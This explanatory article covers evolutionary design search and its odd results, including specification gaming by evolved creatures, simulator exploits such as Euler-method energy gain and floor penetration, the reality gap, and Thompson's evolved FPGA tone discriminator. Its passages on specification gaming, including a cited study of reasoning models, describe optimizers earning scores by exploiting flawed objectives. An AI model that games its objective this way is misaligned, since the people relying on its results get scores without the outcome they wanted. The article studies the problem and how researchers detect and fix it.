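# Unconventional solutions from evolutionary design search, and why they are hard to interpret

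## How search by evolution designs a machine

Evolutionary design search designs things by automated trial and error. A computer program makes a batch of candidate designs, tests each one, keeps those that score best, then makes altered copies of them and tests again. Researchers have used it to design robot bodies, electronic circuits, antennas, lenses and software. Alan Turing proposed a "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, Hans Bremermann ran experiments with one in 1962, and researchers in the United States and Germany developed three versions separately during the 1960s, as Eiben and Smith recount in *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012). All of these are now called evolutionary algorithms.

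Evolutionary search often produces strange designs. Some work well but look like nothing an engineer would draw. Others score highly because of a flaw in the test, and a few work for reasons that the people who ran the search cannot explain. Most of this strangeness comes from the search procedure itself, which is short.

### The loop and its vocabulary

An evolutionary algorithm stores each design as a description called the genotype. The body, circuit or program built from that description is the phenotype, and the rule that turns a genotype into a phenotype is called an encoding. Eiben and Smith give an example in which the phenotype is the number 18 and the genotype is its binary form, 10010. In this example, the algorithm searches only among binary strings.

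Mutation creates a new genotype by making a small random change to an old one. Crossover, also called recombination, combines pieces of two parents. The program then builds and tests each new design, and a fitness function turns its behaviour into a number. If the task is to find the whole number with the largest square, the genotype 10010, which is binary for 18, has a fitness of 18 squared, or 324. Lehman, Clune and colleagues suggest in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that an obvious fitness function for a legged robot is how far it walks before it falls. Selection keeps or breeds the high-scoring designs, and the loop repeats until a design is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

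The encoding limits the search, which can only reach designs that some genotype describes. In *Evolution Gym*, Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues (2022) evolved soft robots made of square cells, each rigid, soft, empty or able to stretch like a muscle. In one version, the genotype was a plain list of cells, and each cell had a 10% chance of changing at every mutation. In another, it was a small network that took a cell's coordinates and returned its material. The network version did well at walking tasks and badly at handling objects. The team guessed that its search favoured simple networks, which produce regular patterns, while a good gripper needs some irregular part. The two versions also used different breeding rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding. It is still a reason to ask how much of a design's oddness came from the task and how much from the encoding.

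### Four walkers

The loop is easy to run by hand with four walking machines, each with a genotype of two numbers, leg length and swing rate. The fitness function is the distance in metres that a walker covers in ten seconds. In this example, each swing moves a walker forward by half its leg length, but the search program receives only the distances, not this rule. A walker with 30 cm legs and two swings a second makes 20 swings of 15 cm, so it scores 3.0 m.

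| Walker | Where it came from | Leg length (cm) | Swings per second | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random start | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | random start | 30 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C | random start | 40 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| D | random start | 10 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| E | mutation of B | 40 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| F | mutation of C | 40 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| G | mutation of E | 40 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| H | mutation of B | 50 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

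Each round keeps the best two of four walkers and gives each survivor one mutated child. In the first round, B and C survive. B's child E happens to get longer legs and scores 4.0 m. C's child F gets a slower swing and scores 1.0 m, worse than its parent. This is normal, because mutation is random and only selection favors better walkers. In the second round, E and B survive, and their children G and H both score 5.0 m. The average score of the four walkers has risen from just under 1.9 m to 4.25 m, though nobody told the program that long legs or quick swings help. Crossover could improve on this in one step by combining H's legs with G's swing rate, which makes a walker that covers 6.25 m.

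Suppose the designer wanted a level body so that these machines could carry a camera. G stays level as it strides, while H, with its longer legs, pitches onto its chest at every swing and shoves itself forward. Anyone watching would reject H, but the selection step uses only a list of numbers, in which G and H are equal. Their crossover child has H's legs, pitches as H does, and outranks both parents. In the next round, G and H tie for the one remaining place, so a random tie-break may eliminate the level gait from the population.

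The same is true beyond toy examples. Eiben and Smith write that selection "only takes fitness information into account". *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on evolving neural networks, shows the whole loop in a few lines of code. The program gets a set of candidates from the algorithm, tests them, and returns one number for each, with no other information about what happened during the test.

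A designer can also specify wishes elsewhere. An encoding that capped legs at 40 cm would have ruled H out, and Bhatia and colleagues required every robot to be in one piece and to contain at least one muscle cell. But somebody has to think of each wish and write it down, and experts leave out what they find too obvious to mention. Lehman and colleagues describe a lens system from an evolutionary algorithm that outperformed designs an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal by a factor of two. The system met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

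### Other ways to search

Evolution is one of several methods that turn scores into designs, and many recent projects use another or combine two.

Gradient-based design calculates which small changes would raise the score. In the toy world, a walker's distance is 5 × leg length in metres × swing rate. At walker B, each extra centimetre of leg therefore adds 0.10 m, and each extra tenth of a swing per second adds 0.15 m. A gradient method gets both slopes from one test and adjusts both numbers together to increase the distance, whereas evolution relies on random mutations that happen to help. This requires a simulator whose every step is differentiable, meaning smooth enough for calculus to trace the score back to each part of the design. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, built one for soft robots. In a forward pass, the program simulates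 the robot and scores its speed. In a backward pass, it calculates how each part of the body affected that speed and adjusts all the parts at once. Ten simulations were enough to reach a working design, whereas evolutionary searches for physical robots have needed thousands or even millions. Matthews and colleagues note that the method is local, so it improves the design it starts with through small changes and may miss a better design that is very different.

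Bayesian optimisation suits tests that are slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model, the surrogate, to all the scores so far. The surrogate predicts the score of any untried design and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method then chooses the next trial using a formula called the acquisition function, which *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes as a trade-off between trying designs that look good and trying designs that are poorly known. After testing A to D, such a method might go straight to long legs with a fast swing, a combination that none of the four has. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for tests that take minutes or hours and for designs with fewer than 20 adjustable numbers. It can do poorly outside those limits. On the cell-by-cell robots of *Evolution Gym*, for example, it lost on most tasks to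 a plain evolutionary algorithm without crossover.

Reinforcement learning usually trains a machine's controller, the program that reads the sensors and drives the motors, without changing the body. The controller tries actions, receives rewards as it goes, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Designers often nest this inside one of the other searches. An outer loop proposes a body, an inner loop trains a controller for it, and the reward that the trained controller earns becomes the body's score. Bhatia and colleagues used evolution for the outer loop. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian optimisation over a genotype of eight numbers. Nesting makes the score harder to interpret, because a low score may mean a bad body or a good body with a badly trained controller.

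None of these methods solves the problem with the camera. Each searches for designs that raise a score someone defined, and a faster search reaches the flaws in that score sooner.

### Specification gaming

This problem is called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm got the reward by flipping the red block over.

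A newer definition, from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), counts any high-scoring action that developers or users did not intend as specification gaming. Taken literally, this is too broad for design search, because nobody intends the particular shape of an evolved machine, and an unforeseen shape may be what the designer hoped for. Krakovna and colleagues put exploits such as flipped blocks on the same spectrum as welcome inventions, and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Someone who knows the goal has to judge the result.

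A design can game its specification in two ways. It may use a loophole in the fitness function, as walker H does. H would travel five metres in any world with the same physics, but distance was the wrong thing to reward. Or it may use a simulator exploit, which gains score from an error or simplification in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A designer can tell the two apart by asking whether the same behaviour would still score well under perfect physics. If it would, the fault is in the fitness function, which the designer has to rewrite; otherwise it is in the simulator. Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994, among the best-known products of the field, did both.

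A flaw in the success rule can be hard to distinguish from a flaw in the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated robot that earns credit for pushing a part in to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The fault could lie with the success rule for checking only depth, or with the simulator for leaving out whatever makes a part hold. The book suggests auditing the success rule against physical outcomes, which would expose the false success in either case, and then redefining success and the reward and relabeling the data.

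### The reality gap

Designs from simulation often do worse when built. The difference between a design's simulated and real behavior is called the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it on a machine much like the toy walkers. It was a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers and whose fitness was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Ten times, they evolved the two numbers in simulation and tested the winner on the real robot. The winners averaged 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the real robot.

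With only two numbers to vary, the team could map the whole space, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. Many settings still produced gaits that covered more than 900 mm in both, so the simulator was accurate over part of the space and good designs were available there, but nothing kept the search in that part. Mouret and colleagues point out that an engineer knows roughly what a simulator gets wrong and avoids relying on it, while an optimiser will use any badly modelled effect that adds distance. Here the simulator was weak at modelling slipping feet and fast, unstable gaits. The same problem should arise in any search that keeps the top score out of thousands, because a simulator's error in a design's favour raises the score just as real merit does.

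The team then made the search optimize both distance in simulation and a running estimate of how far the simulator could be trusted for each gait. They based the estimate on about ten trials with the real robot. The resulting gaits fell short of the best possible, but on the floor they took the robot about as far as in simulation, and farther than the gaits from any other method the team tried.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap differently, as the difference between the simulated and real environments. It calls the drop in results a "performance gap", which for the four-legged robot would be 883 mm. The distinction matters because a simulator can be wrong in ways that don't harm a given design. A performance gap also doesn't always mean that the design exploited an error in the simulator. Real joints wear and loosen with use, which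 can make a robot drift away from its simulated gait even if its score never depended on such an error.

### What it means to interpret a design

People who say they cannot interpret an evolved design may mean that they do not know what it does in every situation it could meet, which parts cause which effects, or whether it will keep working when conditions change.

Observing what an evolved network does may not reveal how it works or whether it will keep working. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which three researchers evolved small neural networks to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ate the food and left the poison, so their behaviour looked clear, but they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment had always presented food and poison in strict alternation, and the networks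 reversed whatever had last brought a reward. This explained how they worked and showed that they would fail if the order were random, so the researchers randomised it.

People can understand how a design works without knowing how well it will perform. The four-legged robot's gait was a one-line formula with two adjustable numbers, which was easy to understand, but the team still had to test the robot on the floor to learn that it would cover less than a third of the predicted distance. People can also get reliable results without being able to explain them. Farmers bred higher-yielding crops and livestock for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was.

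## Virtual creatures that fell and vibrated instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims, then at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, published a system that evolved virtual creatures made of rigid boxes joined together, each with a simple brain that drove the joints. The system simulated each one for about ten seconds, either on a floor with gravity and friction or in water. Sims wrote the physics and the fitness functions but designed none of the creatures. The short film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows some of the best ones swimming, walking, jumping and fighting over a green cube. A reel of "bloopers" shows creatures that earned high scores in ways Sims had not expected.

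### How a creature grew

The genotype was a small diagram of nodes and connections. Each node specified the dimensions of one kind of body part, the type of joint that attached it to its parent, and how many times it could repeat. A connection gave the position, angle and size of the next part. A connection from a node back to itself produced a chain of similar segments, like a snake, and two connections to the same node produced a pair of limbs.

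Each node also held a piece of the brain. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and light. Neurons combined these signals using functions such as sums, products and sine waves, and some neurons produced a rhythm without any input. Effectors turned the results into forces at the joints. Because each part carried its own wiring, a mutation that added a leg also added a controller for that leg. Earlier projects had evolved controllers for stick figures that a person had drawn, but Sims's system evolved body and controller together, so each could adapt to the other.

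A typical run had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and the highest scorers had the most offspring. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a 32-processor machine. A population tended to converge on one kind of creature, but different runs produced very different ones, so Sims did many runs and inspected the most successful creature from each.

### Why falling paid

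For movement on land, Sims measured fitness as a creature's average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. Lehman and colleagues recount that the early winners were tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving.

A tall enough body can score well on average velocity just by falling over. A uniform rod of height L metres, standing on end, has its centre of mass halfway up, directly above its foot. If the rod tips over without its foot slipping, its centre ends up L/2 metres to one side, which averages L/20 metres per second over ten seconds. A 2-metre rod scores 0.1 m/s. A 10-metre rod scores 0.5 m/s, as much as the toy walker G, which strode 5 metres in the same time. The 10-metre rod needs no muscles or brain to do this, and if it starts one degree off vertical, it lands in a little over four seconds, well within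 the ten.

The towers probably came before walkers because evolution could improve them one mutation at a time. Each extra metre of height adds 0.05 m/s to a falling body's score, so almost any mutation that makes it taller helps. A leg that swings at the wrong moment gains nothing, and a useful gait needs a suitable limb, a rhythm and some grip on the ground all at the same time.

Somersaults helped because a plain fall wastes most of a tower's energy. When a falling rod lands, its centre is moving straight down, and the floor stops it. An upright rod of mass m and length L starts with mgL/2 of potential energy, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If all of that became forward motion, the rod would travel at √(gL), which is about 10 m/s for a 10-metre rod. No real tumble could convert all of it, but a body that rolled on after landing could use some of the energy that a plain fall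 loses.

The fault was in the fitness function, not the simulator, because a real tower would fall just as far. Sims fixed it by letting each creature collapse before measuring its speed. The simulator first ran without friction or muscle forces until the height of the creature's centre of mass settled at a stable minimum. Without friction, the floor cannot push a rod sideways, so its foot slides out and its centre of mass drops straight down. The fix removes only the height that a body loses without using its muscles, so a tower with a foot wide enough to stand on could, in principle, still push itself over once its muscles switched on.

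After adding the settling period, Sims got creatures that inched along like caterpillars, crawled on leg-like limbs, or hopped by raising and lowering their arms. Some rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. Unlike creatures that fell, these had to keep moving the limb to keep up their speed. Sims used "walking" for any movement over land and kept the rocking creatures, though few people would call what they did walking.

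### Jumping without leaving the ground

Peter Krčah, at Charles University in Prague, used Sims's approach in a different simulator. Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, also evolved bodies together with their neural controllers. One aim was to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible, and Lehman and colleagues describe the results under two different fitness functions.

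The first was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Most runs worked as Krčah intended and produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally the winner was a tall tower that did not move. If the jumpers were roughly uniform, their centres started at 7.5 cm and peaked at 14.5 cm. A uniform tower 30 cm tall would score higher without moving, because its centre is already at 15 cm.

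Krčah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block stayed on the floor. Some of the new winners were extremely tall and seemed to jump nearly ten times better, but when Krčah watched them, he saw that they were falling over. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up and over, far above the floor. Because the foot was the block that had started lowest, the simulator recorded its height as a jump.

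The body shape suits this trick because a heavy head loses a lot of energy as it falls and a thin pole takes little energy to lift. The foot can therefore rise to almost the full height of the creature. If the tenfold improvement was over the earlier 7 cm jumps, a pole about 70 cm long would be enough to explain it.

The rule was flawed because it chose one block at the start and tracked only that block. Sims had scored jumps by the height of a creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, the upside-down pole would score almost nothing, because its head is on the ground. Lehman and colleagues do not report how Krčah fixed the rule or whether the jumpers improved afterwards.

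### Energy from the time step

Sims's swimmers got their extra speed from the simulator. A physics simulator calculates motion in short time steps. The simplest way to do this, Euler's method, treats the velocity and force at the start of each step as constant until the step ends. Sims's simulator used this method at first, and it worked well for ordinary movement.

The error is easy to calculate for an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Call its position x, its velocity v and its angular frequency ω, which is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x. Over a step of length Δt, Euler's method gives:

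new position = x + vΔt

new velocity = v − ω²xΔt

For each kilogram of weight, the energy is ½(v² + ω²x²). A real frictionless spring keeps this constant. Put the new position and velocity into the formula, and the terms containing xv cancel, which leaves:

new energy = old energy × (1 + ω²Δt²)

The factor is always greater than one, so the oscillator gains energy at every step. The reason is visible on a plot of v against ωx, where the true motion follows a circle. An Euler step moves along a tangent to the circle, so it always ends slightly outside. The next step starts from there and moves farther out.

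The gain depends steeply on how fast the oscillation is:

| Oscillations per second | Time step (seconds) | Energy after ten seconds, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 1.6 | 0.01 | about 21,000 |
| 1.6 | 0.005 | about 147 |

A slow movement gains 10%, which a viewer might never notice, but a movement ten times faster gains so much that the result is nonsense. Halving the time step greatly reduces the error but does not remove it.

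Lehman and colleagues describe some swimmers that twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulating errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A jointed swimmer is more complicated than a weight on a spring, since its muscles add energy and the water removes it, but fast motion causes errors for the same reason. The water resisted any surface that moved against it, so a beating part could push the body along.

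Small parts suited vibration because they are easy to shake. In the version Sims published, the strength of a joint depended on cross-sectional area, while mass depended on volume. Halving every dimension of a creature therefore cuts joint strength to a quarter and mass to an eighth, which doubles the force available per kilogram.

The jumping creatures relied on a separate bug in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air.

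The published simulator used a more accurate method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which samples the forces several times within each step, estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error is too large. For an oscillator with ωΔt = 0.1, Euler's method adds 1% to the energy at every step, while a standard method of this accuracy changes it by roughly a hundred-millionth. The simulator also shortened a step when two parts were about to overlap by more than a set amount. After these repairs, Sims got swimmers that paddled with matching flippers, wagged their tails or wound through the water like snakes. Runs that selected for jumping gave less variety but produced some simple jumpers. Sims concluded that creatures would evolve to exploit any energy leak in a simulator, even one due to rounding errors, and that this was an amusing way to debug the simulator, but not the most practical.

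### Robots that sank into the floor

Nearly twenty years later, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), at Cornell and the University of Wyoming, had a similar problem with soft robots. In *Unshackling Evolution*, they built robots from small cubes called voxels, inside a grid that was usually ten voxels long, wide and high. Two of the four materials acted as muscle and swelled and shrank by 20% in a regular rhythm, one expanding while the other contracted. The other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. Fitness was how far a robot's centre of mass travelled during ten muscle cycles. The encoding was a small network, like one of the two encodings in *Evolution Gym*.

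According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for small robots than for large ones, on the assumption that robots with more voxels were more likely to become unstable. Evolution exploited this by paring bodies down to a few voxels, which gave them very long time steps. In one such step, a voxel at the bottom could go from above the floor to well below it before the simulator detected any contact. The simulator corrected this by pushing the voxel up. The push gave the robot energy, and it came down, sank in again and got another push. The resulting vibration carried it quickly across the ground.

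An idealised voxel shows how much energy the long time step can add. Suppose the voxel reaches the floor at speed v, and the simulator misses the contact for one whole step. The voxel is now at depth vΔt and has not slowed down, although a real floor would have resisted it throughout. If the floor acts as a spring of stiffness k, the voxel has gained ½k(vΔt)² of stored energy without losing any kinetic energy. Doubling the time step doubles the depth and quadruples the added energy. The voxel's total energy is now 1 + ω²Δt² times what it was on arrival, where ω² is k divided by the voxel's mass. Euler's method gives the same factor, but through a different error. Damping and the simulator's actual integration method would change the figure.

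In *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects*, Hiller and Lipson (2014) describe the simulator, VoxCad, and explain why its floor was soft. A stiffer floor needs shorter time steps, and a perfectly rigid one would need infinitely short steps. They therefore gave the floor the same stiffness as the voxel touching it, and accepted that some voxels would sink far into it.

Hiller and Lipson's published rule differs on one point from the account by Lehman and colleagues, who may be describing a different version of the program. In the published rule, the length of a time step depends on the stiffest connection in the body and the lightest voxel attached to it, not on the number of voxels. The rule keeps ωΔt below about 0.16 for every connection, so in the idealised case a missed contact would add only a few per cent to a voxel's energy. Their method also updates a voxel's momentum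 before using it to move the voxel. This order stops the steady growth of energy in an oscillator, so the twitching trick of Sims's swimmers would not have worked in the same way.

The team fixed the vibration by adding damping at the floor, raising the minimum body size and changing how the time step was calculated. The robots that Cheney and colleagues published came from sets of 35 runs of 1,000 generations each, and their movement looked much more like that of animals. One common type arched its back like an inchworm, and another pushed with a large hind leg. A third, named the Jitter, bounced its back section up and down.

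There is some evidence that the Jitter is not a leftover exploit, despite its name. In one set of runs, the team reduced each robot's score in proportion to the number of voxels in its body. Robots that did not face this penalty used significantly more voxels. If tiny bodies still gained free energy, the unpenalised robots should have shrunk too. A more direct check would be to rerun the same robot with a much shorter time step. A real gait should cover about the same distance, while a vibration that depends on missed contacts should fade.

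### What watching could explain

People soon understood each of these tricks once they looked at the creatures. Krčah's scores alone were misleading, because a tenfold improvement looks like success, but anyone watching could see at once that the score came from a pole turning upside down. For this reason, Lehman and colleagues advise people who evolve designs in simulation to watch the results regularly.

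Anyone who knew the fitness function could see how the falling towers and the upside-down poles scored well by watching them move. Watching explained less about the twitching swimmers and the vibrating robots. A viewer could see that a swimmer moved too fast for its small twitches, but had to know about Euler's method to explain the speed. In each case, one flaw accounted for most of the score, so the explanation was easy to test by repairing the flaw and seeing whether the behaviour disappeared.

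The creatures that swam as intended were harder to understand than those that fell or vibrated. Sims found it difficult to work out how some of their brains worked, and noted that some of the neurons might do nothing. One evolved swimmer had four similar flippers, each with its own copy of a small circuit, and signals passed between the circuits and the body. The film shows the creature paddling, but not which connections keep the flippers in time. Sims did not consider this a serious problem. He thought a main benefit of evolution was that it could produce a swimming creature without anyone needing to understand its brain.

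### Recent searches over bodies and controllers

Recent papers on designing bodies and controllers together discuss simulator exploits more often than they describe new ones. *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025), for example, suggests adding noise to the simulation so that a robot cannot rely on the simulator's inaccuracies.

Some recent designs would have looked like cheating to Sims. In *RoboMoRe* (2025), a language model proposes both a robot's body and the reward for training it. One resulting robot, with short legs and a low centre of gravity, rolls along the ground. Another hops sideways. The paper presents these as different gaits suited to different bodies, which is reasonable if the aim is only to travel.

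The flaw behind the vibrating soft robots is still present in widely used simulators, although the best recent evidence comes from a test of simulators rather than a design search. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined robot tasks in which objects suddenly flew out of their containers. In one case, the physics engine PhysX calculated that a can was deep inside the wall of a basket, although the can had moved less than a millimetre in that step. The engine then corrected the false overlap so quickly that it threw the can. Changing the can's mass or making the engine's calculations more thorough did not help. Limiting the speed at which the engine could push overlapping objects apart did help, and with a limit of 0.1 m/s the can stayed in the basket in every position tested. A design search that rewarded speed or height could exploit such an error.

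*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent case in the design of whole machines. AI coding agents were asked to design small robots from standard parts, write the motor programs, and get the robots across obstacles such as walls, gaps and ropes. Fifteen of the initial designs passed in the first simulator, which used public data about the parts. The team built all fifteen, and none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged, joints came apart and gears lifted away from each other. One type of pin could resist a twisting force of only 4.5 newton-millimetres, compared with the value of 24.5 used in the simulator.

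Nehme and colleagues write that a simulator that nobody checks against reality rewards agents for exploiting it. Their fifteen failures are weaker evidence of exploitation than Sims's swimmers are, because even a sensibly designed machine would fall apart if its designer believed the pins were five times stronger than they are. The failures do not show that the search favoured designs with weak joints, but they do show that a design can depend on an error in the simulator without looking strange. A person watching the simulation would have seen a robot cross an obstacle without the twitching or vibration that revealed the older exploits.

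The team corrected the simulator using measurements of the parts and videos of real runs. After that, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course. The team then showed the agents videos of the remaining failures on the two easier levels. One robot had spoked wheels that climbed over bumps in simulation but spun uselessly against a real ridge. Its agent lowered the simulated friction between the plastic and the bumps until the robot failed the same way in simulation, then designed a new robot with rotating legs, which got across. On those two levels, the share of designs that worked in reality rose from 73% to 93%.

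## A circuit that relied on cells it was not connected to

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit without a simulator, so evolution had no simulator errors to exploit. He set up every candidate on a real chip and measured its output. The final circuit could tell a low tone from a high one with very few components. It performed worse when Thompson disabled certain components that had no wire leading to the rest of the circuit. In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell explained most of how the circuit worked, but not how it measured time.

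### The chip and the task

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, which is a grid of small logic cells that software can quickly rewire. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a pre-release Xilinx XC6216. Evolution could use a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could compute a simple logic function of signals from its four neighbours and send the result on. It could also pass a neighbour's signal straight through.

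The genotype was the string of 1,800 bits that configured the corner, 18 bits for each cell. This allows about 10^542 configurations. None of them could damage the chip, so the search needed no rules about which circuits were legal.

The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between high and low. Each high pulse lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. *Creatures from Primordial Silicon*, a magazine article by Davidson that helped make the circuit famous, opens with Thompson saying "go" and "stop" to it, but Thompson's paper reports only tests with tones.

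The task is easy with a clock, because the circuit can count ticks during each pulse. A resistor and a capacitor would also work, since together they change voltage at a slow, known rate. Thompson provided neither a clock nor these components. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a 500-microsecond pulse lasts more than 100,000 times as long as the crossing. Many people told Thompson that the task would be impossible.

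### Logic gates without a clock

A logic gate is supposed to output 0 or 1, but it consists of transistors that amplify voltages. The amplification is so strong that most inputs drive the output to either 5 volts or 0 volts. This takes a few nanoseconds, during which the output passes through voltages that count as neither 0 nor 1.

Digital designers use a clock to keep these voltages from affecting the circuit's results. A gate's output can return to its input, directly or through other gates, only when the clock ticks, and the ticks are far enough apart for every gate to settle. Without a clock, a gate can receive its own output while that output is still changing.

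The simplest example is a gate that inverts its input and feeds the result back to itself. If the output is 1, the input becomes 1, so the output changes to 0, and then back to 1. With a delay of 5 nanoseconds, the output would flip 200 million times a second. It might instead settle at an in-between voltage where input and output are equal. The outcome depends on the amplification and the exact delay, neither of which appears in a logic diagram. A loop with two inversions can hold a value indefinitely, because the signal returns unchanged.

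Thompson left out the clock so that evolution could use all of the chip's physical behavior. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers therefore divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact. Evolution doesn't need these restrictions, because it only has to try a change and measure the result.

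### Scoring and breeding

To test a candidate, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. A device called an integrator added up the output voltage during each tone. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the fitness was:

fitness = | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scores well if its average output differs greatly between the tones. The vertical bars mean that the sign does not matter, so either tone could produce the high output.

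A plain wire from input to output is high half the time for both tones, so it should score zero. But the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies, so when k₁ and k₂ were both 1, wires earned a small score and the search got stuck on them. To prevent this, Thompson set k₁ to about 1/30,731 and k₂ to about 1/30,528, which implies that the two readings for a wire differed by about 0.7%.

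The score also had to reward small improvements. In earlier attempts, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates 0 from 1, and these attempts failed.

The population began as 50 random bit strings. The best circuit of each generation passed unchanged into the next, and offspring filled the other 49 places. The top-ranked circuit had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Crossover had a probability of 70%, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per genotype. Each test took five seconds, so a generation took a little over four minutes and 5,000 generations took about two weeks. Saving data extended the run to between two and three weeks.

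### Five thousand generations

An oscilloscope attached to the output recorded what the best circuit was doing:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V, whatever the input |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V for 1 kHz only |
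| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes |

The ripple in the output at generation 220 was faster than the chip could switch between 0 and 1, so the voltage was wobbling slightly below its normal high level. This was an early sign that the gates were acting as amplifiers. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem absurd to a digital designer.

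The search changed approach along the way rather than steadily refining one idea. By generation 1,400, the circuit responded less cleanly to the 1 kHz tone than it had before, but it separated the two tones better. Later, the high and low outputs swapped, which did not affect the fitness score because the formula ignores the sign. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular retelling, gives the circuit a success rate of more than 50% at generation 1,400, but Thompson's paper contains no such figure. The fitness function compared average voltages instead of counting correct answers, and guessing between two tones would be right half the time anyway.

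The 50 genotypes had become very similar before the scores began to rise, although on a conventional view of these algorithms the search should have stalled once there was little variety left to recombine. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the population kept changing through mutations that did not alter the score. Such a mutation can still put a useful change within reach of the next one.

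### Finding the cells that mattered

Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 and traced every path that could carry a signal to the output. About half of the cells and wires had no such path.

He then looked for connected cells that did nothing. A program picked a cell at random, fixed (or "clamped") its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped. Then it picked another. This is a form of ablation, which means disabling parts to see what changes.

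The method had trouble with cells in the top-left corner of the array that had very little influence. Clamping one of them lowered the score by less than the measurement noise, so the program left it clamped. Once the program had clamped them all, the circuit performed noticeably worse. Thompson finished the job by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change to catch occasional spikes. In the end, he counted 32 cells that contributed to the circuit's behavior.

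Thompson found that clamping some cells harmed the circuit's performance even though they had no path to the output. These cells had to be influencing their neighbours by some other route, and he suggested the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The grey cells are the best-known part of the story, and many retellings exaggerate their importance. In a version quoted on Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012), there are five disconnected cells, and disabling any one of them stops the chip from telling the tones apart. Thompson found that clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner only added unwanted pulses to the output or slightly delayed the response when the tone changed. Clamping one grey cell in the bottom-right corner had a much larger effect. Two working connections ran through that cell, but the clamp left them intact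 and fixed only the result of the cell's own logic function, which no neighbour was using.

### The 1999 analysis

At the start of 1998, nobody knew precisely how the circuit worked. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, wrote that circuits evolved on FPGAs were extremely difficult to analyse, because test equipment could not reach the individual cells and no practical simulation included all the physics the circuits might rely on.

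When Thompson and Layzell returned to the circuit, they wanted to know whether an engineer could rely on it. Evolution had tested it for only five seconds at a time, and some simple circuits run normally for a long period and then abruptly change their behaviour. They did not assume that a functional decomposition, in which each part has its own job, would exist. They drew up eight tactics that could answer questions about the circuit without one:

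- probe signals inside the circuit, or run it in abnormal conditions, such as odd inputs, extreme temperatures or with parts disabled
- apply mathematics to any part that is simple enough
- simulate the circuit
- rebuild it from other components
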